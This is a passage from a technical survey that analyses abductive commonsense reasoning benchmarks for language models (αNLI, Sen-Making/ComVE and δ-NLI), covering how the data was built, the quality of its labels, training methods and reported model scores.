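A split vote doesn't prove that the candidates are equally good. One may be more probable for reasons most people miss, or people may read the story with different background knowledge. The two examples suggest a more basic problem, that the hypotheses aren't rivals.

Sadie could easily have both wanted to reach the top and almost given up on the way. Her ambition explains why she reached the top, and almost giving up explains why she had to push herself. Accepting one explanation gives no reason to reject the other, so Harman's comparison isn't needed to choose between them.

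In Uncle Jock's case, spending a fortune on extravagant things is a way of managing money poorly, so if the first hypothesis is true, the second almost certainly is too. The second must then be at least about as probable as the first, and it should be the right answer, since αNLI defines that as the more probable hypothesis. But the old label matches the first, which is the lovelier explanation in Lipton's sense because it explains how the money went. The even vote may mean that some people judged probability and others judged how much each hypothesis explains.

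So one candidate can be called best only if the candidates compete and there is a shared standard for judging them, and αNLI guarantees neither. The near-unanimous items suggest that this causes no trouble in much of the dataset, often because one candidate is a bad explanation.

### Ranking the whole list

Zhu, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *L2R2*, trained models on each story's full list of hypotheses instead of on pairs. Their version of the messy-house story has four hypotheses: a thief (likely), a cat (possible), a gale that blew the window open (unlikely) and an earthquake (rare). Because any of these could have happened, they argue that a model should learn to rank hypotheses by plausibility instead of classifying them as true or false.

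Zhu and colleagues gave each hypothesis a target y, the fraction of its appearances in which it was the right answer. The model produces its own score s for each hypothesis. In their best system, a formula turns the targets into shares that add up to 1:

share of hypothesis j = e^(y_j) / Σ e^(y_k)

The sum runs over every hypothesis for the story. The same formula turns the model's scores into shares, and training moves these toward the target shares. A typical training story has four plausible hypotheses (y = 1) and nine implausible ones (y = 0), which gives each plausible hypothesis a target share of 13.7% and each implausible one 5.0%.

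This falls short of the theory behind it, which has four grades, because the data mostly have two. A sentence that a worker wrote as plausible will normally appear only as a right answer, so nearly every y should be 1 or 0. If workers had written both the thief and the cat as plausible, the two would get the same target.

Ranking still raised accuracy on the development set, from 85.64% to 88.45% for RoBERTa and from 67.75% to as much as 73.30% for BERT. Zhu and colleagues take BERT's larger gain as a sign that ranking handles adversarial items better. BERT may also have gained more because the filter selected items that were hard for a BERT trained on pairs, and a BERT trained differently makes different mistakes.

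Ranking also made the model less overconfident on at least one close call. Tili wants to escape from prison, and guards later stop and punish the attempt. The two hypotheses are that Tili ran for the gate one night and that Doug made a plan. The ordinary classifier gave the labelled answer, Tili's run, a score of 0.2%, while the ranking model gave it 59%. Both hypotheses could be true, since Doug could have made the plan that Tili then carried out. Each model's two scores must add up to 100%, so neither figure is the probability that Tili ran. The hypotheses can still be ranked by plausibility, because each has its own probability.

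### Letting right answers stand together

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Model with Structural Loss for Language-based Abductive Reasoning*, object to this competition between right answers. If all the shares add up to 1, raising one correct hypothesis lowers another, although a change in a situation can have many possible causes. Their method puts each correct hypothesis in a separate group with all the wrong ones:

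share of correct hypothesis c = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + Σ e^(s_w))

Here w runs over only the wrong hypotheses, so two correct hypotheses can both have shares close to 1. Under a single sum, their shares could average at most one half. This suits Sadie's hike much better.

The method also assumes that all wrong hypotheses are equally wrong. This is harder to defend, because a distractor in αNLI may be a good explanation that is only worse than its partner. The cat, for example, is a reasonable guess, but the thief is a better one. Li and colleagues' method does not allow for a hypothesis that is acceptable but second best, so it turns the task into separating good explanations from bad ones.

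They did, however, add a layer that let the model compare hypotheses by passing information between them before scoring. This greatly improved the AUC, a measure of how reliably right hypotheses score above wrong ones across the whole dataset, but had no significant effect on accuracy. The complete system scored 87.83% on the test set, compared with 84.48% for plain RoBERTa, and the researchers credit most of that gain to the grouping. A model could therefore get nearly all of this accuracy without the comparison layer, although its training still contrasted right answers with wrong ones.

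### Treating explanations as mutually exclusive

Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations*, wanted to avoid plausibility labels altogether because people disagree about them. They ran their method, LiPoR, on αNLI, Sen-Making, δ-NLI and WinoWhy, treating all four as tests of abduction. For αNLI, it works as follows:

1. Give the model both observations and both hypotheses, without saying which hypothesis is right.
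2. Train it to make the ending probable, averaging over the two hypotheses.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work out how much of the credit for the ending belongs to each hypothesis.
4. Penalize the model for dividing the credit evenly.

The last step is the mutual-exclusivity constraint, a penalty equal to the entropy of the credit given to the two hypotheses. Without it, the model learned to predict endings but gave both hypotheses about equal credit. The penalty is 0.69 nats for an even split and 0.23 for a split of 94 to 6, so the model reduces it by giving most of the credit to one hypothesis.

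LiPoR, which trains without labels, scored 71.56% on αNLI. The same base model scored 57.40% when trained without LiPoR's penalty and 50.96% with no training on the task. GPT-3, also with no training on the task, scored 67.54%. RoBERTa scored 85.60% after training on the labels, about 14 points higher than LiPoR.

Part of the shortfall may come from a simplifying assumption. Zhao and colleagues assume that the context gives no information about which hypothesis is true, so they give every hypothesis the same probability before the ending is known. This removes P(h|O1) from the rule for αNLI and leaves only how well each hypothesis predicts the ending. Without that term, the bird explains Jenny's messy house about as well as the thief does.

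The constraint holds for αNLI's labels, since exactly one candidate per item counts as right, but the events described often don't exclude each other. Zhao and colleagues print two test items in which they consider both explanations plausible. In one, Sally goes to Italy and later shows her friends her pictures. The candidate explanations are that she took a lot of pictures while sightseeing and that she took pictures at every place she visited. RoBERTa gave these 72% and 28%, while LiPoR gave them 50% each. The researchers present LiPoR's even split as a strength.

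An even split is better than false confidence, but it still doesn't show how likely each explanation is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that Sally took a lot of pictures sightseeing and a 65% chance that she took some everywhere. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives 55% and 45%, which looks like doubt about what happened even though each explanation is probably true. A model that had learned nothing about the item would also give 50% to each.

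### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Fine-tuned models kept improving until they were close to people. The public leaderboard uses a separate blind test set of 3,040 items. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistent Narrative Prompts on Abductive Natural Language Inference*, list these results on it, ending with their own system, α-PACE:

| System | Year of publication | Leaderboard accuracy |
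|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 83.91% |
| L2R2 | 2020 | 86.81% |
| Structural-loss model | 2021 | 87.83% |
| DeBERTa | 2021 | 89.70% |
| UNIMO | 2021 | 91.18% |
| α-PACE | 2023 | 92.01% |
| People | – | 92.90% |

α-PACE scored 92.54% on the ordinary test set, slightly above the human score of 91.4%. It is built on Google's T5 model and gives three answers per item: whether the first story is plausible, whether the second is, and which hypothesis to choose. It is trained to keep these answers consistent. It processes each item with the sentences in six different orders and takes a majority vote.

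General-purpose chatbots started lower because nobody had fine-tuned them on αNLI. In 2023, Chan and colleagues tested ChatGPT with no examples in the prompt. It scored 71.07% on plain multiple-choice questions and 74.42% when a vote across the six sentence orders decided the answer.

Shahriar, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword*, reported that GPT-4o answered 27 of 30 αNLI items correctly, compared with 25 for GPT-4 and 19 for GPT-3.5. Thirty items are too few to rank GPT-4o against GPT-4. A model that gets 27 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 74% to 97%. The items also came from αNLI's training data, which was not adversarially filtered, so 90% on them is less impressive than 90% on the test set.

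In *Abductive Computational Systems*, Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 86.2% on the test set, again without examples. They call the result "merely indicative" because test data may have leaked into the model's training text. Developers train models on text gathered from the internet, which can include public datasets, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Leakage could also come from ROCStories, the source of αNLI's observations, which has been public since 2016. A model that has memorized a full story can draw on what happened between the first and last sentences, even if the αNLI item itself was not in its training text.

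In August 2026, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues tested four open models on 400 αNLI items in *CEDAR-GRPO*. They kept αNLI out of the training data to see whether training on other abductive tasks would carry over to it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question and training favors those that earn more reward. One version rewarded only correct answers. The full version also rewarded reasoning that another language model judged to cover the details of the evidence and move from the evidence to the explanation.

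| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.25% | 71.75% | 72.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.25% | 74.00% | 75.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.25% | 73.50% | 78.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.50% | 78.75% | 80.00% |

Every model improved, but some of the differences are tiny. Qwen3-4B scored only half a point higher with the full reward than with the simpler one, a difference of two items. All four models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show what 2026 frontier models can do.

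One item shows how a model's reasoning can lead to the worse explanation. Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily. The two candidate explanations are that he made a wish with a penny or on a shooting star. A model trained only for correct answers chose the star, with the reasoning that tall buildings blocked the sky and Brad saw the star's reflection in the water. This story is consistent, but it requires several facts that the item doesn't mention. The model trained with the full reward chose the penny, with the reasoning that people throw coins into fountains and Brad was looking down.

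For the DeepSeek model, Salimi and colleagues also measured how often the written reasoning included arguments against rival explanations. The average score rose from 0.79 to 1.29 across ten datasets as accuracy improved. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that these arguments caused the gain on αNLI. A language model did the scoring, which the researchers acknowledge is partly circular because the training rewards relied on similar judgments.

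### Whether a score in the high 80s shows comparison

A solver that rejected every broken story and guessed on the rest would score about 88.9%. It could therefore match the scores of L2R2, the structural-loss model and Llama 3.1 70B without ever comparing two plausible explanations. Those models may have compared them, but accuracy alone is not evidence that they did. The results of the fine-tuned models of 2020 are consistent with making no such comparison, because they did well where people agreed and were close to guessing where people disagreed.

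The scores do show that models know a good deal about everyday events. Chan and colleagues trained a version of α-PACE on only 100 items, and it still reached 83% on the test set. A model has much less chance to learn how the workers wrote their wrong answers from 100 items than from 169,654, so most of this accuracy probably came from knowledge the model already had.

Scores above 88.9% would be better evidence of comparison if the labels were more reliable. The majority in ChaosNLI agrees with the development set's labels on only 89.4% of items, while α-PACE matches them on 93.15%. α-PACE differs from the labels on about 105 items and the crowd majority on 163, so on at least 58 items α-PACE chose the labeled answer when most of a hundred people chose the other. Its answers on those items may be better than the crowd's, or it may have learned the workers' habits from the training set.

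A fairer test of comparison would use only items where the distractor makes a coherent story and a large majority of people still prefer the other candidate. ChaosNLI already supplies the votes for the development set. Someone would still have to check which distractors are coherent, as Bhagavatula and colleagues did for 1,000 test items.

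## Sen-Making: saying which statement is absurd and why

In Sen-Making, a model reads an absurd statement, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge", and has to choose the sentence that explains why it is absurd. Most of the wrong answers are true but don't explain the absurdity, for example that an elephant cannot eat a fridge. In αNLI, most of the wrong answers describe unlikely events, so a model can often reject them without comparing explanations.

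Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Make Sense?*, introduced the dataset as a pilot study of 2,021 items. Every item has two statements with nearly the same wording, one sensible and one absurd, and three candidate reasons for the absurdity. In one task the model picks the statement that makes sense, and in the other it picks the reason. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, give the elephant item in full:

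- Sensible statement: John put a turkey into a fridge.
- Absurd statement: John put an elephant into the fridge.
- Reason 1: An elephant is much bigger than a fridge.
- Reason 2: Elephants are usually white while fridges are usually white.
- Reason 3: An elephant cannot eat a fridge.

The first reason is right, and it relies on the unstated fact that nothing fits inside something much smaller than itself. The second is false, because elephants are grey, and colour is irrelevant anyway. The third is true but irrelevant, because an elephant doesn't need to eat a fridge to be inside one.

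The pilot study used pairs of statements because almost any single statement has a counterexample. John might have put a toy elephant into the fridge, but the turkey is still more reasonable. Choosing between the statements therefore means judging which is more plausible in general, like comparing the priors of rain and an elephant in the wet-lawn example before anyone has looked at the grass. There is no outcome to explain, so only the choice of reason could test abduction.

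### How annotators wrote the pilot

Seven annotators wrote the items, and two of the researchers checked each one. The annotators could read sentences from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, for inspiration. For example, "restaurants provide food" and "hospitals provide medical care" led to an item in which a man goes to a restaurant for treatment after a car crash.

The guidelines called for everyday knowledge that any literate person would have. Distractors had to stay on topic and preferably repeat the main words of the absurd statement, so a distractor for the elephant item should mention both the elephant and the fridge. Wang and colleagues also required distractors to be true, because other researchers had found that models could often choose the right ending for a ROCStories story without reading the story. If the distractors were false, a model could reject them without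 considering how they related to the statement. All of these rules were flexible, and Wang and colleagues kept some items that broke them.

The pilot has few of the cruder annotation artifacts. The sensible and absurd statements both average 8.26 words, while the right reasons average 7.63 words and the distractors 7.77. Among the words that differ between the sensible and absurd statements, negative words such as "not" and "can't" occur 55 times in the sensible statements and 53 times in the absurd ones.

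### Choosing the most predictable sentence

The pilot had no training set, so the researchers tested language models by measuring how predictable they found each sentence. For a sentence of n words, the score is

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to word i given all the other words in the sentence. The exponent keeps long sentences from scoring worse just for being long. A lower score means a more predictable sentence, and the model's answer is the statement with the lower score. The score resembles perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, but perplexity normally uses the probability of each word given only the words before it.

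Suppose a model reads "he put an elephant into the fridge" and gives "elephant" a probability of 0.001 and each of the other six words 0.5. The score is about 4.9. If "turkey" gets 0.05 in the same position and the other words stay at 0.5, the score is about 2.8, so the model chooses the turkey. (These probabilities are invented.)

To choose a reason, the researchers joined the absurd statement to each candidate with the words "is against common sense because" and compared the scores of the three resulting sentences. This method is rough because the score covers every word of the reason, so a distractor that uses very common words can beat a relevant reason that uses rarer ones.

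| Solver | Choosing the statement | Choosing the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ELMo | 69.4% | 33.4% |
| BERT | 70.1% | 45.6% |
| ELMo, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 34.6% |
| People | 99.1% | 97.8% |

ELMo, another language model from 2018, did about as well as BERT at picking the absurd statement but no better than chance at picking the reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT did better on the reasons because its original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning on general knowledge helped ELMo recognize absurd statements but hardly helped it explain them. For example, the fine-tuned ELMo correctly identified as absurd the statement that the USA is in the northeastern part of New York, but it still chose the wrong reason.

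The human scores are higher than they would be on unselected items, because at least three people tried each item and the researchers rewrote or dropped any that more than half got wrong. With three testers, every item that counted had at least two right answers, so the human score could not have been below 67%. The paper doesn't report how many items failed, so it is unclear how much this raised the score. The researchers did not remove items that BERT failed. When they asked people about their mistakes, most turned out to be lapses of concentration.

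### The larger version

In 2020 the dataset grew to 11,997 items for SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language-processing systems. This version, called ComVE (Commonsense Validation and Explanation), has 10,000 training items, 997 development items and 1,000 test items. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the items, and the organisers accepted only about 30% of submissions. The same worker wrote both statements and all three reasons in an item, so each label initially reflected one person's intention, which the organisers then checked.

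A third subtask asked systems to write the reason themselves.

| Subtask | Entries | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: choose the statement | 39 | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| B: choose the reason | 27 | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| C: write the reason | 17 | 2.10 out of 3 | 2.58 out of 3 |

The human scores for the first two subtasks are the same as in the pilot. Wang and colleagues note that these scores come from trial data, not from the test set used for the systems. People and systems, whose scores differ by two or three points, were therefore tested on different items, and the pilot had already filtered the items given to people.

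The winners of subtasks A and B both added facts from ConceptNet to a language model. The facts made little difference, since the team Solomon reached 96.0% on A and 94.0% on B by fine-tuning RoBERTa without extra resources. In the pilot, BERT scored only 45.6% on choosing the reason. Newer models account for some of the improvement, but the 2020 systems also had 10,000 training items from which to learn what a correct reason looks like.

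### Copying the question

In subtask C, three workers rated each written reason from 0 to 3, giving 1 to a reason that only negated or paraphrased the statement and 3 to a solid explanation. The organisers also computed BLEU by comparing each answer with three human-written reasons. BLEU measures shared word sequences and worked poorly for αNLG.

BLEU worked no better here. Jon, Fajcik and colleagues (2020), in *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, tried submitting the absurd statement as the reason for its own absurdity and got a BLEU score of 17.23, which would have placed fourth out of the 17 entries. Copying scores well because a reason such as "an elephant cannot fit into the fridge" shares most of its words with the statement "John put an elephant into the fridge". The system that people rated highest had a lower BLEU score, 15.7.

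BLEU scores and human ratings had a correlation of 0.83 across all the entries, because many systems did badly on both. Among the five systems with the highest BLEU scores, the correlation was only 0.095. Jon and colleagues came first on BLEU but tied for fourth in the human ratings.

### Why the organisers thought it was easy

Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to the design of subtask A, which only requires picking the less plausible of two statements, and partly to how much everyday knowledge models learn from their training text. They also list several flaws in the data.

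Negative words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" are about three times as common in right reasons as in distractors in the training set, but only about 40% more common in the development and test sets. If exactly one of the three reasons contains a negative word, the training set's ratio gives odds of roughly 3 to 2 (60%) that this reason is right. The test set's ratio gives odds of roughly 1.4 to 2 (41%), which is only eight points better than guessing. A model could therefore learn to rely on negation in training but gain little from it on the test set, so negation alone cannot explain a score of 95%.

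Length is another clue, since the right reasons are about 4% longer than the distractors in the training set and about 10% longer in the development and test sets. Of the 1,997 development and test items, 12 repeat an absurd statement from the training set and 36 repeat a right reason.

Repeated patterns may matter more. Dozens of items follow the pattern "put X into Y" or "X is bigger than Y", and hundreds of workers probably thought of the same familiar comparisons. A model could learn that when someone puts one thing into another, the right reason is usually about size, and then get the elephant item right without knowing how big elephants are.

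To give workers ideas, the organisers showed them sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday facts. The top three systems also used this collection, so a system could have had access to the sentence that inspired a test item.

A partial-input baseline given only the three reasons would show how much these flaws help, but neither paper reports one. Jon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used the model they had trained to write reasons to choose among the three candidates, picking the one that was most predictable under the model given the statement. It got about 73% of the development items right, while their system trained to choose reasons got about 94%. For this task, the writing model was trained only on right reasons, while the other system was trained on right and wrong reasons side by side, so it could also learn how workers write distractors. That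 may account for part of the 21-point gap, although the two systems also used different underlying models.

### ComVE in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ComVE, but mostly to study something other than accuracy. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran 75 models on three datasets, including ComVE's choice between two statements. Accuracy generally rose with size within each model family, but they mainly studied whether a model's explanation of its answer is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into an item, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

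On ComVE, the inserted words changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, only 1.4% of the time. This suggests that its choices did not depend on incidental wording, though it could still have relied on a pattern like "put X into Y", which an extra adjective leaves intact. An insertion can also change the right answer, since a "miniature" elephant might well fit into a fridge. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that some altered items may have two absurd statements or none.

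They also point out that a model's explanation may match its real reason only because training has taught it to say what people would say. A model that says an elephant is too big for a fridge has given the right reason, but it may not have used that reason to reject the statement. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem by rewarding two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted word only when it had changed their answer. They kept ComVE out of the training data to test whether the effect carried over, so their results measure faithfulness, not accuracy.

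Researchers also still use the subtask of writing reasons. In one ComVE item, the statement is that an inverter, a device that converts electric current, was able to power the continent. In 2020, Jon and colleagues' best system generated the reason that an inverter cannot power a continent, which only negates the statement. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on synthetic sentences generated the reason that an inverter can't do this because of its size and energy requirements. Without fine-tuning, the same model generated the reason that the claim defies the laws of physics and engineering, which is too vague to explain much. Subtask A now exists in other languages too. *MuDRiC* (2025) adapts an Arabic translation of it into several dialects.

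None of these four papers reports how well frontier models choose the reason a statement is absurd. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues still listed the competition winner's 95.0% as the best result. A stronger model would have little room to improve on that, especially because some labels are doubtful.

### True but irrelevant

αNLI defines the right answer as the hypothesis that is most probable given the observations. Under that rule, a Sen-Making item whose distractors are all true would have no right answer. If a reason r is certainly true, then P(r) = 1, and P(r|O) = 1 whatever the outcome O may be. Elephants are bigger than fridges and cannot eat them, no matter what John did, so both reasons are equally probable.

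When an item's distractors are true, a model has to choose between the candidate reasons by relevance. A reason is relevant if, together with ordinary background knowledge, it shows what is wrong with the statement. Lipton distinguishes likely explanations from lovely ones, which would give someone the most understanding. True distractors make all the candidates equally likely, so the model can only choose by loveliness. αNLI doesn't require this, so Sen-Making would be the more interesting test if its distractors were reasonable explanations.

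Many of the wrong reasons explain nothing. One development item reads "I screamed when I hit my foot against the pillow." The candidate reasons are that a pillow is used for sleep, that a pillow is soft, and that you can hit your foot on things. Only softness helps explain why the scream is odd. A model can check the reasons one at a time and stop when it finds one that bears on the statement. Jon and colleagues' system wrongly chose sleep, which was a failure to recognize relevance rather than to compare two good reasons.

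Other items do require a comparison. For the man who went to a restaurant for treatment, the right reason is that restaurants don't have doctors or medical treatment. One distractor, that restaurants are usually too noisy for a patient, is a real but much weaker objection, so it resembles the sprinkler in the lawn example. The other, that the city has different types of restaurants, is irrelevant. Bhagavatula and colleagues counted coherent distractors in αNLI, but neither Sen-Making paper counts how many items have a relevant distractor, so we can't say what accuracy a model could reach by checking relevance alone.

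Jon and colleagues' error analysis shows what can happen when two reasons are relevant. Their system missed 58 of the 997 development items. They judged 41 of these to be clear mistakes by the system and the other 17 to be problems with the item. Some had typos, some had no right answer, and in others the statement wasn't absurd, such as the claim that a cat watches TV. In several cases they thought that the system's choice was at least as good as the labelled one:

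| Statement | Labelled reason | Reason the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| An apple can voice an opinion. | An apple has no mouth. | An apple cannot speak. |
| Today I went to Mars. | Mars is a star. | No one has ever walked on Mars. |
| The grass is purple. | Eggplants are purple, and grass is a different colour from an eggplant. | Chlorophyll absorbs blue and red light but produces no purple pigment. |

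The label for the apple is defensible. "An apple cannot speak" almost repeats that the statement is wrong, much as "dormitive power" almost repeats that opium puts people to sleep, while the missing mouth helps explain why. The label for Mars is false, since Mars is a planet. For the grass, the reason labelled correct is a comparison with a vegetable rather than an account of where the colour comes from, which reverses the preference in the apple item. The labels therefore don't follow a single standard for the best reason, as with the labels for Sadie's hike and Uncle Jock's money in αNLI.

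These 17 items are 1.7% of the development set. The true share of flawed items is probably higher, because Jon and colleagues looked only at the items their system got wrong.

### Explaining an event or defending a verdict

Zhao and colleagues included Sen-Making among their four tests of abduction. They looked for datasets in which an observed outcome depends on an explanation and plausible explanations must be told from implausible ones. To fit Sen-Making into this form, they negated the absurd statement. The restaurant item has an empty context, and its outcome becomes "it is not true that he was sent to a restaurant for treatment".

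Choosing the reason a statement is absurd can be seen as abduction, because an absurd statement is an anomaly that calls for explanation. Peirce's schema starts from a surprising fact, which here could be that a grammatical sentence about putting an elephant in a fridge sounds so wrong. This is to be expected if elephants are much bigger than fridges, but the fact that elephants cannot eat fridges does not explain it. The right reason can also explain general facts about the world, such as why people don't keep elephants in fridges (elephants are too big) or why ambulances don't stop at restaurants (there are no doctors there).

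Choosing between known facts can be a way of finding an explanation, as long as there is something to explain. For example, someone who knows that it rained and that the sprinkler ran can still ask which of them wet the lawn. So the fact that the reasons are known to be true beforehand does not by itself count against this reading.

A Sen-Making item usually has no observed outcome to explain. Nobody has observed that the man was not sent to a restaurant. The reader concludes it from what restaurants are like, so the reason supports the outcome. In abduction, the outcome supports the explanation, as wet grass is evidence of rain, but nobody comes to believe that elephants are big because it is absurd to put one in a fridge. The Sen-Making question is therefore Hempel's second kind, a request for grounds to believe something. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by defining an outcome as either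 an event that the explanation causes or a conclusion that it leads to. That definition is broad enough to include Sen-Making, but it also includes valid deductive arguments such as "Elephants are bigger than fridges, and nothing fits inside something smaller, so no elephant fits inside a fridge."

Abduction would instead treat the absurd statement as an observation to be explained. If John really did put an elephant into the fridge, the best explanation is that it was a toy. The pilot's designers used pairs of statements to avoid this counterexample. Zhao and colleagues' experiments contain a similar case. They used GPT-3 to generate candidates so that they could train their method, LiPoR, without human-written ones. For a man who poured orange juice on his cereal, they asked why this was not sensible, and GPT-3's output was that orange juice does not go well with cereal. They also asked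 why he did it, and the output was that he wanted a healthy breakfast. The second answer would explain the event, as a hypothesis in αNLI would, but it served as the implausible candidate in their training data.

LiPoR reached 65.5% on Sen-Making when trained without labels on the human-written candidates, compared with 43.0% for GPT-3 without training on the task and 93.1% for RoBERTa with labels. Its penalty for dividing credit evenly between explanations added only two points, compared with 14 on αNLI. Treating the candidates as mutually exclusive may matter less when they are facts that can all be true together.

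The purple grass example shows the difference between explanation and justification most clearly. The comparison with an eggplant gives a reader grounds to deny that grass is purple, but it doesn't explain why grass isn't purple. The candidate about chlorophyll is at least an attempt at an explanation, yet the dataset labels it incorrect. One disputed item can't show how the other 11,996 work, but no rule in the guidelines would have led its writer to prefer the explanation.

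## δ-NLI: judging whether new evidence helps or hurts a hypothesis

In δ-NLI (pronounced "delta-NLI"), a model is given a hypothesis and a new piece of evidence, and must predict whether the evidence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. It doesn't have to decide whether the hypothesis is true, and it isn't given a competing hypothesis. The name is short for defeasible natural language inference. An inference is defeasible if further information can weaken or overturn it. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, give the example of a drinking glass that falls. Most people infer that it broke, but are much less sure if they learn it landed on a pile of laundry.

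An item has up to three parts:

- The premise describes a situation, and the reader takes it as true.
- The hypothesis is something that might also be true of that situation.
- The update is a new sentence, consistent with the premise. If it makes people find the hypothesis more likely, it is a strengthener, and if less likely, a weakener.

In one item, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Workers wrote these updates, among others:

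| Strengtheners | Weakeners |
|---|---|
| The men are holding pitchforks. | They are wearing backpacks. |
| The men are facing their granary. | One man is using his binoculars. |
| The dog is a sheep dog. | The men are studying a tour map. |

The model sees one update at a time and chooses between the two labels, so guessing gets about half the items right.

### Captions, events and social norms

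Rudinger and colleagues took their premises and hypotheses from three existing datasets. SNLI supplied about 10,000 pairs in which the premise is an image caption. Nearly all are neutral, meaning the caption neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis, so new information can strengthen or weaken the hypothesis.

ATOMIC is a collection of 877,000 short descriptions of what an everyday event usually implies about the people involved. For example, if "PersonX adopts a cat", PersonX might buy cat litter, feel loved, or come across as wanting companionship. δ-NLI uses the event as the premise and one of these descriptions as the hypothesis. Learning that PersonX needs a barn cat to deal with mice would weaken the hypothesis that PersonX wants companionship.

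SOCIAL-CHEM-101 contains 292,000 statements of social norms, such as "It is good to respect your parents." The δ-NLI items based on these statements have no premise, only a norm and an update. For example, an update saying that the parents are abusive weakens the norm about respecting them.

| Part of δ-NLI | Hypotheses | Strengtheners | Weakeners | Updates in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
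| SNLI | 9,986 | 46,448 | 45,850 | 1,837 |
| ATOMIC | 24,000 | 21,690 | 21,290 | 4,138 |
| Social norms | 9,854 | 49,364 | 46,434 | 9,439 |

(A hypothesis counts once for each premise it appears with.)

### How workers wrote and checked the updates

The researchers recruited 230 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk through a paid test. For each SNLI or ATOMIC pair, a worker wrote one strengthener and one weakener. The researchers suggested starting a weakener by imagining a situation where the premise is true but the hypothesis is wrong. An update could not contradict the premise, simply negate the hypothesis, or repeat it. For the social norms, workers completed the thoughts "this makes sense especially if" and "this makes sense unless". They could also tick a box to say no update was possible.

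According to the paper, five workers did each of these jobs. That fits the counts for SNLI and the social norms, which have about five updates of each type per hypothesis, but not the count for ATOMIC, which has slightly fewer than one.

Three other workers then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot".

| Updates | Raters confirmed the label | Raters chose the opposite | Raters chose neutral | Raters did not agree |
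|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI strengtheners | 89.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| SNLI weakeners | 77.2% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 12.9% |
| ATOMIC strengtheners | 87.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| ATOMIC weakeners | 69.0% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| Norm strengtheners | 90.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| Norm weakeners | 84.6% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 10.2% |

Raters confirmed weakeners less often than strengtheners in every part of the dataset, possibly because it is hard to cast doubt on a statement without contradicting it. One worker tried to weaken the hypothesis that an old man in his workshop is working by adding that he is wearing pajamas and chuckling. This might suggest a hobby, but a man can work in his pajamas, so a rater could easily see no effect.

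### What the label measures

The definition of a strengthener leads to a simple condition. Let H be the hypothesis, U the update and C the premise (C for context, which keeps P free for probability). By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hypothesis after the update is

P(H|U, C) = P(U|H, C) P(H|C) / P(U|C)

The update is a strengthener if this is greater than P(H|C), the probability before the update. That happens exactly when P(U|H, C) is greater than P(U|C). The second of these can be split according to whether the hypothesis is true:

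P(U|C) = P(U|H, C) P(H|C) + P(U|not-H, C) (1 − P(H|C))

This is a weighted average of P(U|H, C) and P(U|not-H, C). A number exceeds the average of itself and another number only if it exceeds the other number. So, as long as the premise has not already settled whether H is true, U strengthens H exactly when

P(U|H, C) > P(U|not-H, C)

An update strengthens a hypothesis if the update is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For example, a farmer on a hillside is more likely to be holding a pitchfork than another man there would be. This comparison doesn't depend on the hypothesis's prior probability, so a model can label the update correctly without estimating how likely the men were to be farmers before the update. In αNLI, by contrast, the prior often decides the answer, as it does between the thief and the bird in Jenny's story.

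The condition also shows what the label leaves out. Suppose the two men must be farmers, hikers or something else, and we learn that the dog is a sheep dog. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Before the update | Chance of a sheep dog if true | Product | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.35 |
| Hikers | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.50 |
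| Something else | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.15 |

The sheep dog raises the probability that the men are farmers from 0.20 to 0.35, so the right label is "strengthener". But they are still more likely to be hikers, so someone who had to accept the best hypothesis would reject "farmers" even though the evidence had just helped it. A weakener can also leave a hypothesis far ahead of its rivals, for example by lowering its probability from 0.95 to 0.80. The label gives the direction in which the probability moves, not which hypothesis is best.

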